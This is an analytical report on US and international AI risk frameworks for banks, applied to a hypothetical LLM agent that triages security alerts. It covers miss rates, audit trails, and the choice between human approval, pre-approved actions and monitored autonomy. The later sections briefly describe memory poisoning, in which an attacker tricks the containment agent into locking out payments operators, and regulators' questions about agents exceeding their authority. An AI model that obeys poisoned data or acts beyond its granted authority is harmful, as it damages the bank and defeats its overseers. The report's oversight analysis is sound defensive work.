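On 19 February 2026, the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, a set of 230 control objectives for banks, insurers and other financial firms. A control objective states what a safeguard must achieve and leaves the method to the firm, which is close to what the Coordinating Council had asked for. The framework is voluntary (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026). A bank could use it to decide what its human reviewers must do and how well, but it could also meet every objective on paper without catching more attacks.

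The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, developed the framework with more than 100 financial institutions. They worked under the Coordinating Council and its AI Executive Oversight Group, and government agencies also took part. According to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, the Treasury published a lexicon at the same time so that legal, technical and business staff would use the same terms.

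### The questionnaire, the matrix and the guides

The framework extends NIST's general AI risk framework, which has four functions. Under Govern, a firm sets policies and responsibilities. Under Map, it describes each AI system and where it could do harm. Under Measure, it tests the system, and under Manage, it acts on the results. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) counts 81 objectives under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage. KPMG contributed to the framework and sells services to help firms use it.

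A firm starts with a questionnaire about its use of AI, its suppliers, its governance and the sensitivity of its data. The answers determine which of four adoption stages it is in, and each stage has more objectives than the one before. KPMG gives 21 objectives for the first stage and 230 for the last. Counts of 126 and 193 circulate for the two middle stages.

| Stage | How the firm uses AI | Objectives |
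|---|---|---|
| Initial | Not in critical functions or business decisions | 21 |
| Minimal | Isolated tools for non-critical tasks, without sensitive data | 126 |
| Evolving | AI drives some outcomes, but not critical business decisions | 193 |
| Embedded | AI makes autonomous decisions and works in critical functions | 230 |

A risk and control matrix lists the objectives, pairs each one with a risk and gives some guidance on implementation. The first, GV-1.1.1, requires a firm to identify the laws, contracts and sector rules that apply to its AI, build them into its policies and operations, and check that it keeps complying as they change.

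A guidebook explains how to use the questionnaire and the matrix. A reference guide of more than 400 pages gives five sample controls for each objective, or 1,150 in all, and examples of evidence. KPMG describes the samples as illustrative, so a bank that copies them may not satisfy a regulator.

### A bank that buys a triage tool

Suppose a US national bank with $40 billion in assets buys a triage tool from a vendor. A classifier scores each alert, then an LLM agent searches the SIEM, writes a summary and either closes the alert or sends it to an analyst. The agent can propose disabling an account, but an analyst has to approve it. As in the illustrative SOC, the tool closes about 9,790 of 10,000 alerts a day and misses one real attack every two days. The bank's only other AI helps staff write emails.

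This bank's stage is hard to determine. Evolving fits better than Minimal, even though the bank has two unconnected tools, because the triage tool reads sensitive login records and closes alerts by itself. If the bank regards security monitoring as a critical function, Embedded may fit best.

A bank chooses its own workload when it chooses its stage, because placing itself at Minimal would put off 67 objectives that apply at Evolving and 104 that apply at Embedded. The questionnaire classifies the whole organisation, so a bank with little AI could get a low stage even if one of its tools makes thousands of decisions a day without anyone watching. It would be safer for the bank to pick the stage that fits its riskiest tool.

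### Eight requirements for the tool

The table applies eight parts of the framework to this bank. Govern 6.1.1 and Manage 3.1.5 are control objectives, as Illinois Lawyer Now summarises them. The other six are NIST subcategories, under which the matrix groups its more detailed objectives, usually three to five in each. The evidence column contains suggestions for this bank and does not come from the reference guide.

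| Requirement | What the bank must show | Evidence that would do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 6.1.1: choosing suppliers | It checked the vendor's security, privacy protection and contract terms | A trial on the bank's own alerts, with planted attacks | How good a tool must be before the bank buys it |
| Manage 3.1.5: monitoring suppliers | It tracks the vendor's risks and compliance with the contract | Notices of model changes, with a retest after each | Whether the vendor must report changes by its own suppliers |
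| Govern 2.2: training | Staff have the training they need for their duties | Analysts' results on planted alerts | The pass mark |
| Map 3.5: human oversight | It has defined, assessed and documented how people oversee the tool | Written review rules, and the share of the tool's planted misses that reviewers caught | Whether anyone must review closed alerts |
| Measure 2.5: validity and reliability | The tool works, and the bank has recorded where test results may not apply | Missed attacks and false alarms for each type of alert | The acceptable rate of missed attacks |
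| Measure 2.4: monitoring in use | It monitors how the tool behaves in production | Planted attacks every month | How many attacks to plant |
| Measure 2.8: transparency and accountability | It has examined the risk that nobody can explain a decision | Logs from which an investigator can retrace a closure | How long to keep the logs |
| Manage 2.4: switching off | Named staff can override the tool or shut it down | A drill in which they do so | Who handles the alerts while it is off |

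The last column is similar to the complaint about "human oversight" in the industry's guidance. The framework breaks oversight into smaller pieces, but the bank still has to supply the numbers. That is probably unavoidable, since a fixed miss rate would make little sense for a chatbot or a credit model.

Human oversight depends heavily on how the bank reads the word "assessed". The bank could document how analysts review flagged alerts, with a manager confirming once a year that the document is up to date, or it could test the reviewers with planted attacks. Both could count as assessment, but only the planted attacks would reveal a team that agrees with whatever the tool recommends.

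The second half of Measure 2.5, on recording where test results may not apply, is useful because the vendor's test report may come from a sample in which a fifth of the alerts were attacks, or from companies with no payments department. If the bank writes that down, it has a reason to test the tool on its own alerts. The Cyber Risk Institute's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, proposes the term "confabulation" for output that is consistent and seems logical but is factually wrong. This is one error to test for, and the invented VPN session in the Singapore login example fits the definition.

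### Noticing when the tool gets worse

Suppose the vendor replaces the LLM inside the tool, and the share of attacks it misses rises from 5% to 15%. The bank would then miss 1.5 attacks a day instead of 0.5. On a dashboard, the number of closed alerts would rise only from about 9,791 to 9,792, and accuracy would fall by 0.01 percentage points. The bank could monitor the tool every day and document that monitoring thoroughly without noticing that misses had tripled.

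The Cyber Risk Institute argues that generative AI needs continuous monitoring and spot-checks by experts, because its output can vary even under identical conditions. Spot-checks can find invented records in summaries, but the bank would again need to plant test attacks to find out how many the tool misses.

How reliably they reveal a decline depends on how many the bank plants. The table shows two possible rules for raising an alarm.

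| Attacks planted a month | Alarm if the tool misses | Chance of an alarm at a 5% miss rate | Chance of an alarm at a 15% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 or more | 26% | 82% |
| 60 | 6 or more | 8% | 90% |

With 20 planted attacks, the bank would have a false alarm about every four months, and staff might start to dismiss real ones. Sixty planted attacks would be noticeably better. These figures assume that the planted attacks are varied and realistic. Both rows and the dashboard would meet a requirement to monitor the tool in production.

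### Retracing a closed alert

Suppose the bank discovers a fraud in June and traces it to a login in March, and the tool had closed the alert about that login. To find out why, an investigator needs the agent's searches, their results (including empty ones), and the model version. If the vendor deletes these records after 30 days, the investigator has only the summary and cannot tell whether the agent invented a VPN session or stopped searching too early, two errors that need different fixes.

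Lowenstein Sandler reads the framework as covering audit trails for decisions and logging across systems. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, in its response to the Financial Stability Board, gives a fuller list of what a firm might keep for a high-risk use: the versions of the model and its components, the prompts, the sources and tools available to the system, its permissions and the points at which a person approves. Such a file would let the bank rerun the March alert and see whether the current version makes the same mistake, although an LLM may not give the same answer twice. The file would not show that the approving analyst had read anything, so the bank would also need to log which records the analyst opened.

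### What the contract has to cover

The bank depends on the vendor for much of this evidence. Manage 3.1.5 includes monitoring the vendor's compliance with the contract, but the contract may promise only that the tool will be online 99.9% of the time. The bank would have to negotiate for advance notice of model changes, access to the logs and permission to plant attacks. A large bank can probably get these terms. A small one may have to accept the standard contract, and could then meet the objective without getting the information it most needs.

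The vendor may also rent its LLM from another company and not know when that company changes it. The Cyber Risk Institute recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components and data sources behind each AI system. With this list, the bank would know which LLM it relies on. It might also find that the triage tool and the payments software use the same cloud supplier, so one failure could stop payments and leave the SOC with 10,000 unsorted alerts.

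### US model risk guidance after SR 11-7

KPMG lists SR 11-7 among the references for the new framework. This 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve covered how American banks should develop, validate and monitor models. On 17 April 2026, two months after the framework came out, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the guidance. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

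The replacement, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition excludes software that follows fixed rules without such theories. The bank's triage process therefore falls into three parts.

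| Part | Example | Does SR 26-2 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rule | Raises an alert when two logins are too far apart | No, because it follows a fixed rule |
| Classifier | Scores the alert at 80 | Probably, because it produces a statistical estimate |
| LLM agent | Searches for a VPN session and closes the alert | No, because it is generative and agentic |

The guidance covers the classifier but not the agent, which decides whether anyone sees the alert. The bank could validate the classifier thoroughly and learn little about how often the agent closes real attacks. Even for the classifier, the guidance has limited force, since the OCC states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

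Banks still have to manage generative AI even though the guidance leaves it out. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that the agencies direct banks to use their broader risk management for these systems. The agencies also announced a request for information on AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

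The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November by giving its examiners a framework for what it calls "Super Intelligence" (OCC, 2026). The term covers what regulators used to call AI, and the framework is aimed mostly at generative and agentic systems. Its 16 components include human control, testing, suppliers and audit records. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains that the framework adds no new requirements, but that a bank should consider keeping records that would let it reconstruct significant AI actions. It is debatable whether closing one alert counts as significant, but the bank would be wise to assume that it does, because nobody knows at the time which closures are mistakes.

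The OCC's four sample risk tiers depend more on what a system can do than on how sophisticated it is. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) repeats the example of a simple agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts documents. By that logic, the bank could lower its tool's tier by having the agent recommend closures instead of carrying them out. People would then have to decide on 9,790 more alerts a day, work the bank bought the tool to avoid.

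State-chartered banks have other supervisors. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued its own framework for examiners in September, and each state can decide whether to use it, according to National Law Review's *State Regulators Sharpen Focus on AI Risk Management and Supervision*.

### NIST's draft for AI in cyber defence

The Treasury's framework covers every use of AI in a financial firm, from lending to customer service, so little of it is specific to a SOC. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile is more relevant. It builds on the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, adding advice on securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

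The two frameworks differ in how they would treat a missed attack. Under the Treasury's framework, the closed Singapore alert is mainly evidence about whether an AI system is reliable. The Cybersecurity Framework's outcomes include analysing suspicious events and triaging incident reports, with or without AI. A bank that started from those outcomes would test the whole process, including detection rules that never fire and analysts who approve wrong closures, and might find that the AI tool was not the weakest part.

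The Profile does not set an acceptable miss rate either. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an online reference page, still listed it as a preliminary draft in May 2026, after comments had closed on 30 January. The bank can use both the Profile and the Cyber Risk Institute's framework, because the institute has already mapped its framework to the Cybersecurity Framework.

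### Fewer missed attacks, or better paperwork?

Two banks with the same tool could both meet the eight requirements. The first files the vendor's test report, a review policy and a list of staff who attended training. The second plants 60 attacks a month and finds that the tool tends to close impossible-travel alerts when there are no failed logins. Suppose these closures account for 0.3 of the 0.5 attacks missed each day. The second bank stops the tool from closing these alerts and sends all 60 such alerts a day to analysts, which takes 15 hours' work. If the analysts recognise 80% of the attacks among them, the second bank's misses fall from 0.5 a day to 0.26, or from about 183 a year to 95, while the first bank's stay at 183.

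The improvement came from changing what the tool was allowed to close. The framework could prompt a bank to run the tests that led to this change, but the bank could also satisfy it with weaker evidence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* argues more generally that complying with a risk framework does not establish how reliable an agent is, because such frameworks assess the institution and how it manages risk.

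Lowenstein Sandler is more optimistic about the framework, which it calls a "systems blueprint". The firm expects examiners to ask which system enforces each control and what evidence shows that the control works. If examiners did ask that, and rejected policy documents as an answer, the first bank would have to start testing. But the OCC has since given its examiners a different structure, with 16 components instead of 230 objectives, and told them that banks need not use it to assess themselves. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that US regulators are asking banks about AI agents in cyber defence, but does not link the questions to the Treasury's framework.

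If documenting each of the 193 objectives for an Evolving firm took ten hours, the total would be 1,930 hours, about a year's work for one person. At a small bank, that person might well come from the security team.

There seems to be no public count of the firms that have adopted the framework. The Cyber Risk Institute gave no figures in its response urging the Financial Stability Board to cite the framework in the final report. A survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries suggests that many banks still have much work to do. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 18% had fully working AI governance and 42% had no defined way to shut down a model that crossed its limits. Manage 2.4 would require such a procedure. The survey concerned credit and risk decisions, not SOCs, and one of its sponsors, SAS, sells risk software to banks.

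Even a high adoption rate would not show that banks were missing fewer attacks. To test that, several banks would have to run the same planted attacks before and after adopting the framework, while other banks ran them over the same period without adopting it. No bank appears to have published such a comparison.

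## Human approval against fast attacks

When a bank requires a person to approve every response to an attack, the attacker keeps going until that person answers. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that defences need to work at machine speed because attacks increasingly do. Meanwhile, US regulators are asking banks how they approve what their AI agents do. Both concerns are reasonable, but a bank may not be able to satisfy both on the same alert. It may contain the attack too late if it waits for approval, but it may lock out its own payments team if it acts without it.

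### What the 29 minutes measures

Adrian and colleagues cite a report by the security company CrowdStrike in which intruders took an average of 29 minutes to start moving through a network after breaking in, and only seconds in the fastest cases. Most of the attacks used no malicious software and moved through authorised routes, as an attacker with a stolen password would. CrowdStrike sells tools that stop such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the attacks appearing fast.

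In the Singapore example, the attacker logged in at 09:05, so an intruder moving at average speed would reach another system at 09:34. Suppose that at 09:12, a minute after the attacker registered the new phone, the triage tool recommends disabling the account. The hypothetical global bank gives its reviewer five minutes, so an answer would come by 09:17. The credit union gives its reviewer 30 minutes, so an answer could come as late as 09:42, eight minutes after the intruder had reached another system.

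The 29-minute average may make approval look safer than it is. Nine intruders who took 10 minutes each and one who took 200 would have the same average. Even the global bank could be too slow to stop the nine, because its reviewer might not answer until 12 minutes after the login.

Automation would not stop the fastest intruders either. CORTEX took a median of 152 seconds to investigate an alert, and some intruders had moved further into the network by then. Adrian and colleagues therefore also recommend limiting how far an intruder can get, for example by dividing the network into segments. They write that faster defence does not remove the need for strong human oversight, but they do not specify which actions a person should approve or give figures for how often automated containment locks out innocent users. Their note presents their own views, not necessarily the IMF's.

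### What supervisors are asking

The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC have been questioning banks of all sizes about AI agents, in writing and verbally, according to an October 2026 Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times. The agencies asked what limits banks place on the agents, how banks monitor and approve the agents' actions, and whether anyone can trace a decision afterwards. They also asked how a bank would stop an agent from exceeding its authority and how it would shut one down. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, who said the agencies were still gathering information and not yet giving banks instructions.

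Three weeks later, the OCC issued its examiners' framework on "Super Intelligence". According to Greenberg Traurig, examiners may consider how much harm an action could do and whether the bank could reverse it. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), which draws on a law firm's analysis, reports the OCC's warning that someone who just clicks "approve" does not provide real oversight. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that reviewers of higher-consequence systems need enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. An analyst with 20 seconds to decide seems to lack that practical ability, even if the bank's policy allows them to intervene.

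The framework still leaves the bank to choose between approval and speed. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that the top risk tier covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. An agent that can disable the accounts that release payments probably belongs in that tier, which would suggest tighter limits. But the OCC also names defence against cyber threats as a benefit of AI, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes the framework's wording as largely permissive, with suggestions of what a bank "may" or "could" do.

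Mayer Brown calls the OCC the first federal bank regulator to publish an AI-specific framework. In *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), Goodwin took the three agencies' planned request for information as a sign that formal guidance would follow. For now, a bank supervised by the Fed or the FDIC has the questions but no comparable framework showing how examiners might judge its answers.

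UK authorities put more emphasis on speed. In their joint statement of May 2026, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury tell firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can work about as fast as AI-driven attacks. The statement does not mention human approval, but it tells firms to limit the operational risks of fixing software weaknesses faster, including through automation. The same caution makes sense for automated containment. A month later, CMORG advised firms only to explore automating their first response.

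In the EU, the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, issued a joint statement on preventing, detecting and managing AI-assisted attacks. According to Linklaters (2026), the statement's suggestions include patching software proactively, using AI in continuous monitoring to detect attacks sooner, and testing continuity plans against AI-assisted attacks and failures of several systems at once. The statement creates no new obligations.

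Earlier detection gives the approver more time without locking anyone out, but it may leave the approver with less evidence. An alert at 09:06 instead of 09:12 would give the approver six more minutes. But the attacker had not registered the new phone by 09:06, so the login would look much more like an ordinary VPN connection.

The European Central Bank (ECB) went further than the joint statement in July, when it told the banks it supervises to submit plans for AI-enabled threats by the end of October. Khaleej Times reports that supervisors also want euro-area banks to be able to switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. A bank that shuts down a containment agent during an attack still needs some other way to contain the attack.

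### The Financial Stability Board's draft

The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026) published its report on responsible AI adoption in June as a consultation draft. It asked for comments on 12 proposed practices, so the wording may change. According to its presentation, the FSB does not intend the practices as an international standard. Skadden nevertheless expects them to influence supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

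Practice 10 calls for human oversight that suits the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. Under the draft, oversight is meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Incentives are a useful addition to the OCC's list. Analysts could become too reluctant to approve lockouts, because they will hear from an angry colleague within minutes if they wrongly approve one, while the damage from refusing to contain a real attack may not come to light for weeks. If their manager also counts how many requests they handle per hour, they have a reason not to look closely at any. The FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of reviewers' decisions.

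The draft lists forms of oversight that a firm can combine. The FSB considers human approval of every decision suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. This does not settle what to do about a stolen account, where both matter. Besides approval and monitoring, the draft includes a "human in command", who sets the limits for a highly autonomous system, and a "kill switch", which lets people halt a system completely or move its work back to staff in stages.

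For agents, the FSB suggests requiring approval at checkpoints before high-risk actions and setting triggers for switching between forms of oversight. It also tells firms to investigate reviewers who always approve an agent's recommendations. The agent may be right, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But in the illustrative SOC, only 4.5% of flagged alerts are real attacks, so a reviewer who approved containment for all of them would be wrong about 200 times a day.

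Practice 11 of the FSB's draft covers cyber and IT risk. According to the draft, human approval is hard to sustain because an agent may take hundreds of steps and make an error in any of them, and people cannot realistically watch every decision in real time as a bank uses more agents. The FSB suggests that people may need AI to monitor the agents, although the firm and its staff remain accountable.

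Attackers can also feed an agent malicious data to change how it behaves over time, which the FSB calls memory poisoning. An attacker who could not reach the payments system might instead trick the containment agent into locking out the payments system's operators. An approver could prevent this, but only by checking records that the attacker had not altered.

### Two rules for the same action

The Australian guidance, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, comes closest to stating which actions can go ahead without a person. It requires human approval for "state-changing" actions and permits autonomy for narrow, preapproved and reversible actions. However, disabling one employee's account could fall under both rules, because it changes the state of a system but is also narrow and reversible.

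Read literally, the approval rule would require human approval for almost all containment, leaving the autonomy rule with almost nothing to permit. This is probably not the intended meaning, because the guidance also suggests that AI could run several response plans in parallel at machine speed while people oversee high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, the AI would only propose containment for a person to review. For recovery, the guidance requires approval before destructive or irreversible steps, such as rolling back data.

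On this reading, people can approve routine containment in advance. The bank still has to decide how uncertain a case must be before someone reviews it, and the guidance gives no figure.

### When acting without approval pays

A bank can estimate that figure by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *W* the cost of wrongful containment and *D* the cost of delay, meaning the extra damage an attacker does while the bank waits for approval. Acting at once costs *W* if the alert is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. Waiting costs *D* if the alert is real, so its expected cost is *pD*. Acting without approval pays only if

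*pD* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or *p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*)

This has the same form as the threshold for escalating an alert. Suppose wrongful containment costs $50,000, because the employee misses an afternoon's payments, and delay in containing a real attack costs $950,000. These figures, and all the costs below, are illustrative. The threshold is 50,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 5%. In the illustrative SOC, an average flagged alert has a 4.5% chance of being real, just below the threshold, so the bank should wait. Waiting would cost an average of $42,750 per alert, compared with $47,750 for acting.

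A bank should not base its policy on a difference that small. If delay cost 20% more, the threshold would fall to 4.2% and acting would be cheaper. Few banks could estimate the cost of an attack to within 20%. The rule is more useful for showing what would change the answer by a wide margin.

One such change is to choose an action that staff can reverse quickly, which lowers *W*. The action must also stop the attack, so the table includes only the delay cost that each action would avoid.

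| Action | Cost if the alert is false | Delay cost avoided if it is real | Threshold | Act on an average flagged alert (4.5%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the payments system | $5,000,000 | $950,000 | 84% | No |
| Disable the account until the next morning | $50,000 | $950,000 | 5.0% | No |
| Disable the account, with staff ready to restore it in ten minutes | $10,000 | $950,000 | 1.0% | Yes |
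| Hold the account's outgoing payments for ten minutes | $5,000 | $475,000 | 1.0% | Yes |
| End the session and ask for a new login code | $500 | $0 | None | No |

Holding payments does half as much harm as a ten-minute lockout, but it also prevents only half as much damage because the attacker can still read files. The two actions therefore have the same threshold. The last action does the least harm and is the easiest to reverse, but it is useless here because the new code would go to the phone that the attacker registered at 09:11.

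The harm a reversible action can do also depends on the time of day. A ten-minute hold at 09:12 might only annoy the employee, but the same hold just before the daily payment deadline could cost the full $50,000. A bank could therefore let the agent act alone in the morning and require approval near the deadline.

Measures that limit the damage from an attack raise the threshold. If network segments and clean backups cut the cost of delay to $200,000, the threshold for an overnight lockout rises from 5% to 20%, and the bank has less to lose by waiting. UK supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to examine "bare metal" recovery, which uses systems entirely separate from the bank's main technology, according to Khaleej Times. Such systems are expensive, but one benefit is that staff can take longer to decide.

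### How long the approver takes

The cost of delay also depends on how quickly somebody answers. Suppose an intruder who has not yet moved on is equally likely to do so in any minute, and takes 29 minutes on average. Suppose also that the bank's loss comes from that move. The chance that the intruder moves during a wait of *t* minutes is then 1 − *e*^(−*t*/29). The table uses a loss of about $1.47 million, which keeps the cost of a 30-minute wait at $950,000. The cost of wrongful containment is still $50,000.

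| Wait for approval | Chance that the intruder moves on | Cost of delay | Threshold for acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 16% | $233,000 | 18% |
| 30 minutes | 64% | $950,000 | 5.0% |
| 60 minutes | 87% | $1,288,000 | 3.7% |

When an alert has a 4.5% chance of being a real attack, waiting for human approval is the better choice if it takes no more than about 36 minutes. A bank with an investigator always on duty can therefore require approval for the same action that a bank with nobody awake at 03:00 should automate. Wrongly locking an account automatically also does less harm at night, provided somebody restores it before the employee starts work.

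An approver who usually answers in five minutes may take much longer during a large attack. If ten requests arrive together and one analyst spends five minutes on each, the last three wait 40 to 50 minutes for an answer. In those three cases, acting without approval would have done less harm than waiting, even if the alerts were no more likely than average to be real. When many accounts are attacked at once, the alerts probably are more likely than average to be real.

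### Three forms of approval

A bank can require approval for each action, approve a class of actions in advance, or let the agent act while people monitor it and can stop it. The class in this comparison is any impossible-travel alert where somebody registers a new phone within ten minutes of the login. If this pattern appeared in 40% of the real attacks that the tool flags and 0.5% of the false alarms, it would match 3.8 real attacks and one false alarm on an average day. This means 79% of the matches would be real, far above the 5% threshold.

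The table applies each arrangement to the illustrative SOC's 209 flagged alerts a day. It assumes a 30-minute wait for approval and reviewers who make no mistakes. In the second row, alerts outside the class still wait for a person.

| Arrangement | Real attacks that wait | Wrongful containments | Daily cost at $50,000 per wrongful containment | Daily cost at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 9.5 | 0 | $9.0 million | $9.0 million |
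| Approve a class in advance | 5.7 | 1 | $5.5 million | $5.4 million |
| Act on every flagged alert, with monitoring | 0 | 200 | $10.0 million | $2.0 million |

The totals are far too high for a real bank because they are based on the assumption that every flagged alert involves an account that can release payments, so only the comparison between arrangements is useful. Monitoring is the most expensive arrangement if a wrongful lockout costs $50,000, and the cheapest if staff can restore accounts quickly enough to cut that cost to $10,000. Advance approval costs about the same either way because it causes only one wrongful lockout a day.

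#### Approving each action

Requiring approval for each action lets a person check each alert before anyone loses access. The approver may know the employee is travelling or find a VPN session that the agent missed. Approval also leaves a record of who was responsible. The assistants at Exeter Finance and Tyson Foods worked under this rule.

The main objection is that careful approval takes too long. The 209 requests would take about 52 hours of analysts' time a day, and attackers would keep their access while the requests waited. Analysts could spend less time on each request, but that would come closer to clicking through approvals, which the OCC does not count as oversight.

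Careless approval also lowers the threshold for acting without approval. In Microsoft's trial, analysts accepted 54% of wrong "malicious" verdicts. If reviewers approved wrongful lockouts at the same rate, approval would prevent only 46% of them. The threshold would fall from 5% to 2.4%, and the bank would do better to act on an average flagged alert without asking. The 54% may be too high for this SOC, because analysts in the trial knew that four in five "malicious" verdicts were correct.

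#### Approving a class in advance

Approving a class in advance lets people test the rule before an attack. They can try it on last year's alerts, count how many innocent employees it would have locked out, and run planted attacks against it. They can also write down the exact conditions, the permitted action and who agreed to it, which would answer several of the US regulators' questions. This arrangement best fits the Australian guidance's conditions for autonomous action.

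Its main weakness is that nobody reviews the individual case, and the conditions may stop distinguishing attacks from normal activity. If the bank gave 300 employees new phones on a day when its VPN routed most connections through Singapore, many of those employees would match the pattern and the agent would lock them out. An attacker who learned the rule could also evade it by waiting 11 minutes before registering a phone, or trigger it on other people's accounts to lock them out.

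Limiting the number of automatic actions would contain much of this damage. For example, the agent could disable up to five accounts an hour by itself and need approval for any more. The FSB suggests triggers of this kind for moving between forms of oversight. However, in a real attack on 20 accounts, 15 would have to wait for a person's approval when delay is most dangerous. The bank could shorten that wait by having the sixth alert page a senior investigator instead of joining the normal queue.

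The bank would also need to review the class regularly. At about five matches a day, analysts could check every one afterwards in little more than an hour, so the rule would be much easier to supervise than 209 requests. If the share of real attacks among the matches fell, the bank would have a reason to suspend the rule. Analysts would still need to plant test attacks to find out whether real ones had stopped matching it.

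#### Monitoring with a stop control

Monitoring suits attacks that move faster than anyone can answer a request. If the analyst is busy, the employee waits instead of the attacker.

However, monitoring doesn't reduce analysts' work if every lockout needs a proper check. The SOC would still have 52 hours of reviews a day, and it could not restore 200 innocent employees within ten minutes without many more staff. If those employees had to wait until the afternoon, the cost of each wrongful lockout would rise back towards $50,000, and monitoring would lose its advantage. Monitoring works better when the agent acts on few alerts or when the temporary action does little harm.

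A stop control also doesn't restore accounts that the agent has already disabled. National Law Review treats suspending an AI system and reversing its harmful actions as separate capabilities that a bank should consider. A drill should therefore test whether the stop control works and measure how long staff take to restore the accounts. The bank also has to know which accounts the agent disabled and why, because restoring all of them could let the attacker back in.

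Stopping the agent during a real attack also removes the automated defence the bank was relying on. The Australian guidance advises organisations to test how their defence would continue if an AI tool failed or was compromised. The bank could switch the agent off during a simulated attack and see whether analysts still know how to contain an account by hand, and how many accounts they can contain in 30 minutes.

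#### Combining them on one alert

A bank can use different forms of approval for different parts of a response. In the Singapore example, the agent could hold the account's outgoing payments at 09:12 under an advance approval and ask an analyst to authorise disabling the account. The hold would stop the attacker from sending money while the analyst looked for a VPN session, and a false alarm would delay the employee's payments by only a few minutes.

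The bank would still have to decide what happens if the hold expires at 09:22 and nobody has answered. Releasing the payments would make the hold almost useless against an attacker willing to wait ten minutes. Extending the hold would be safer early in the day, but as the payment deadline approached, even a short, reversible hold would start to become as disruptive as the lockout that the bank had wanted a person to approve.
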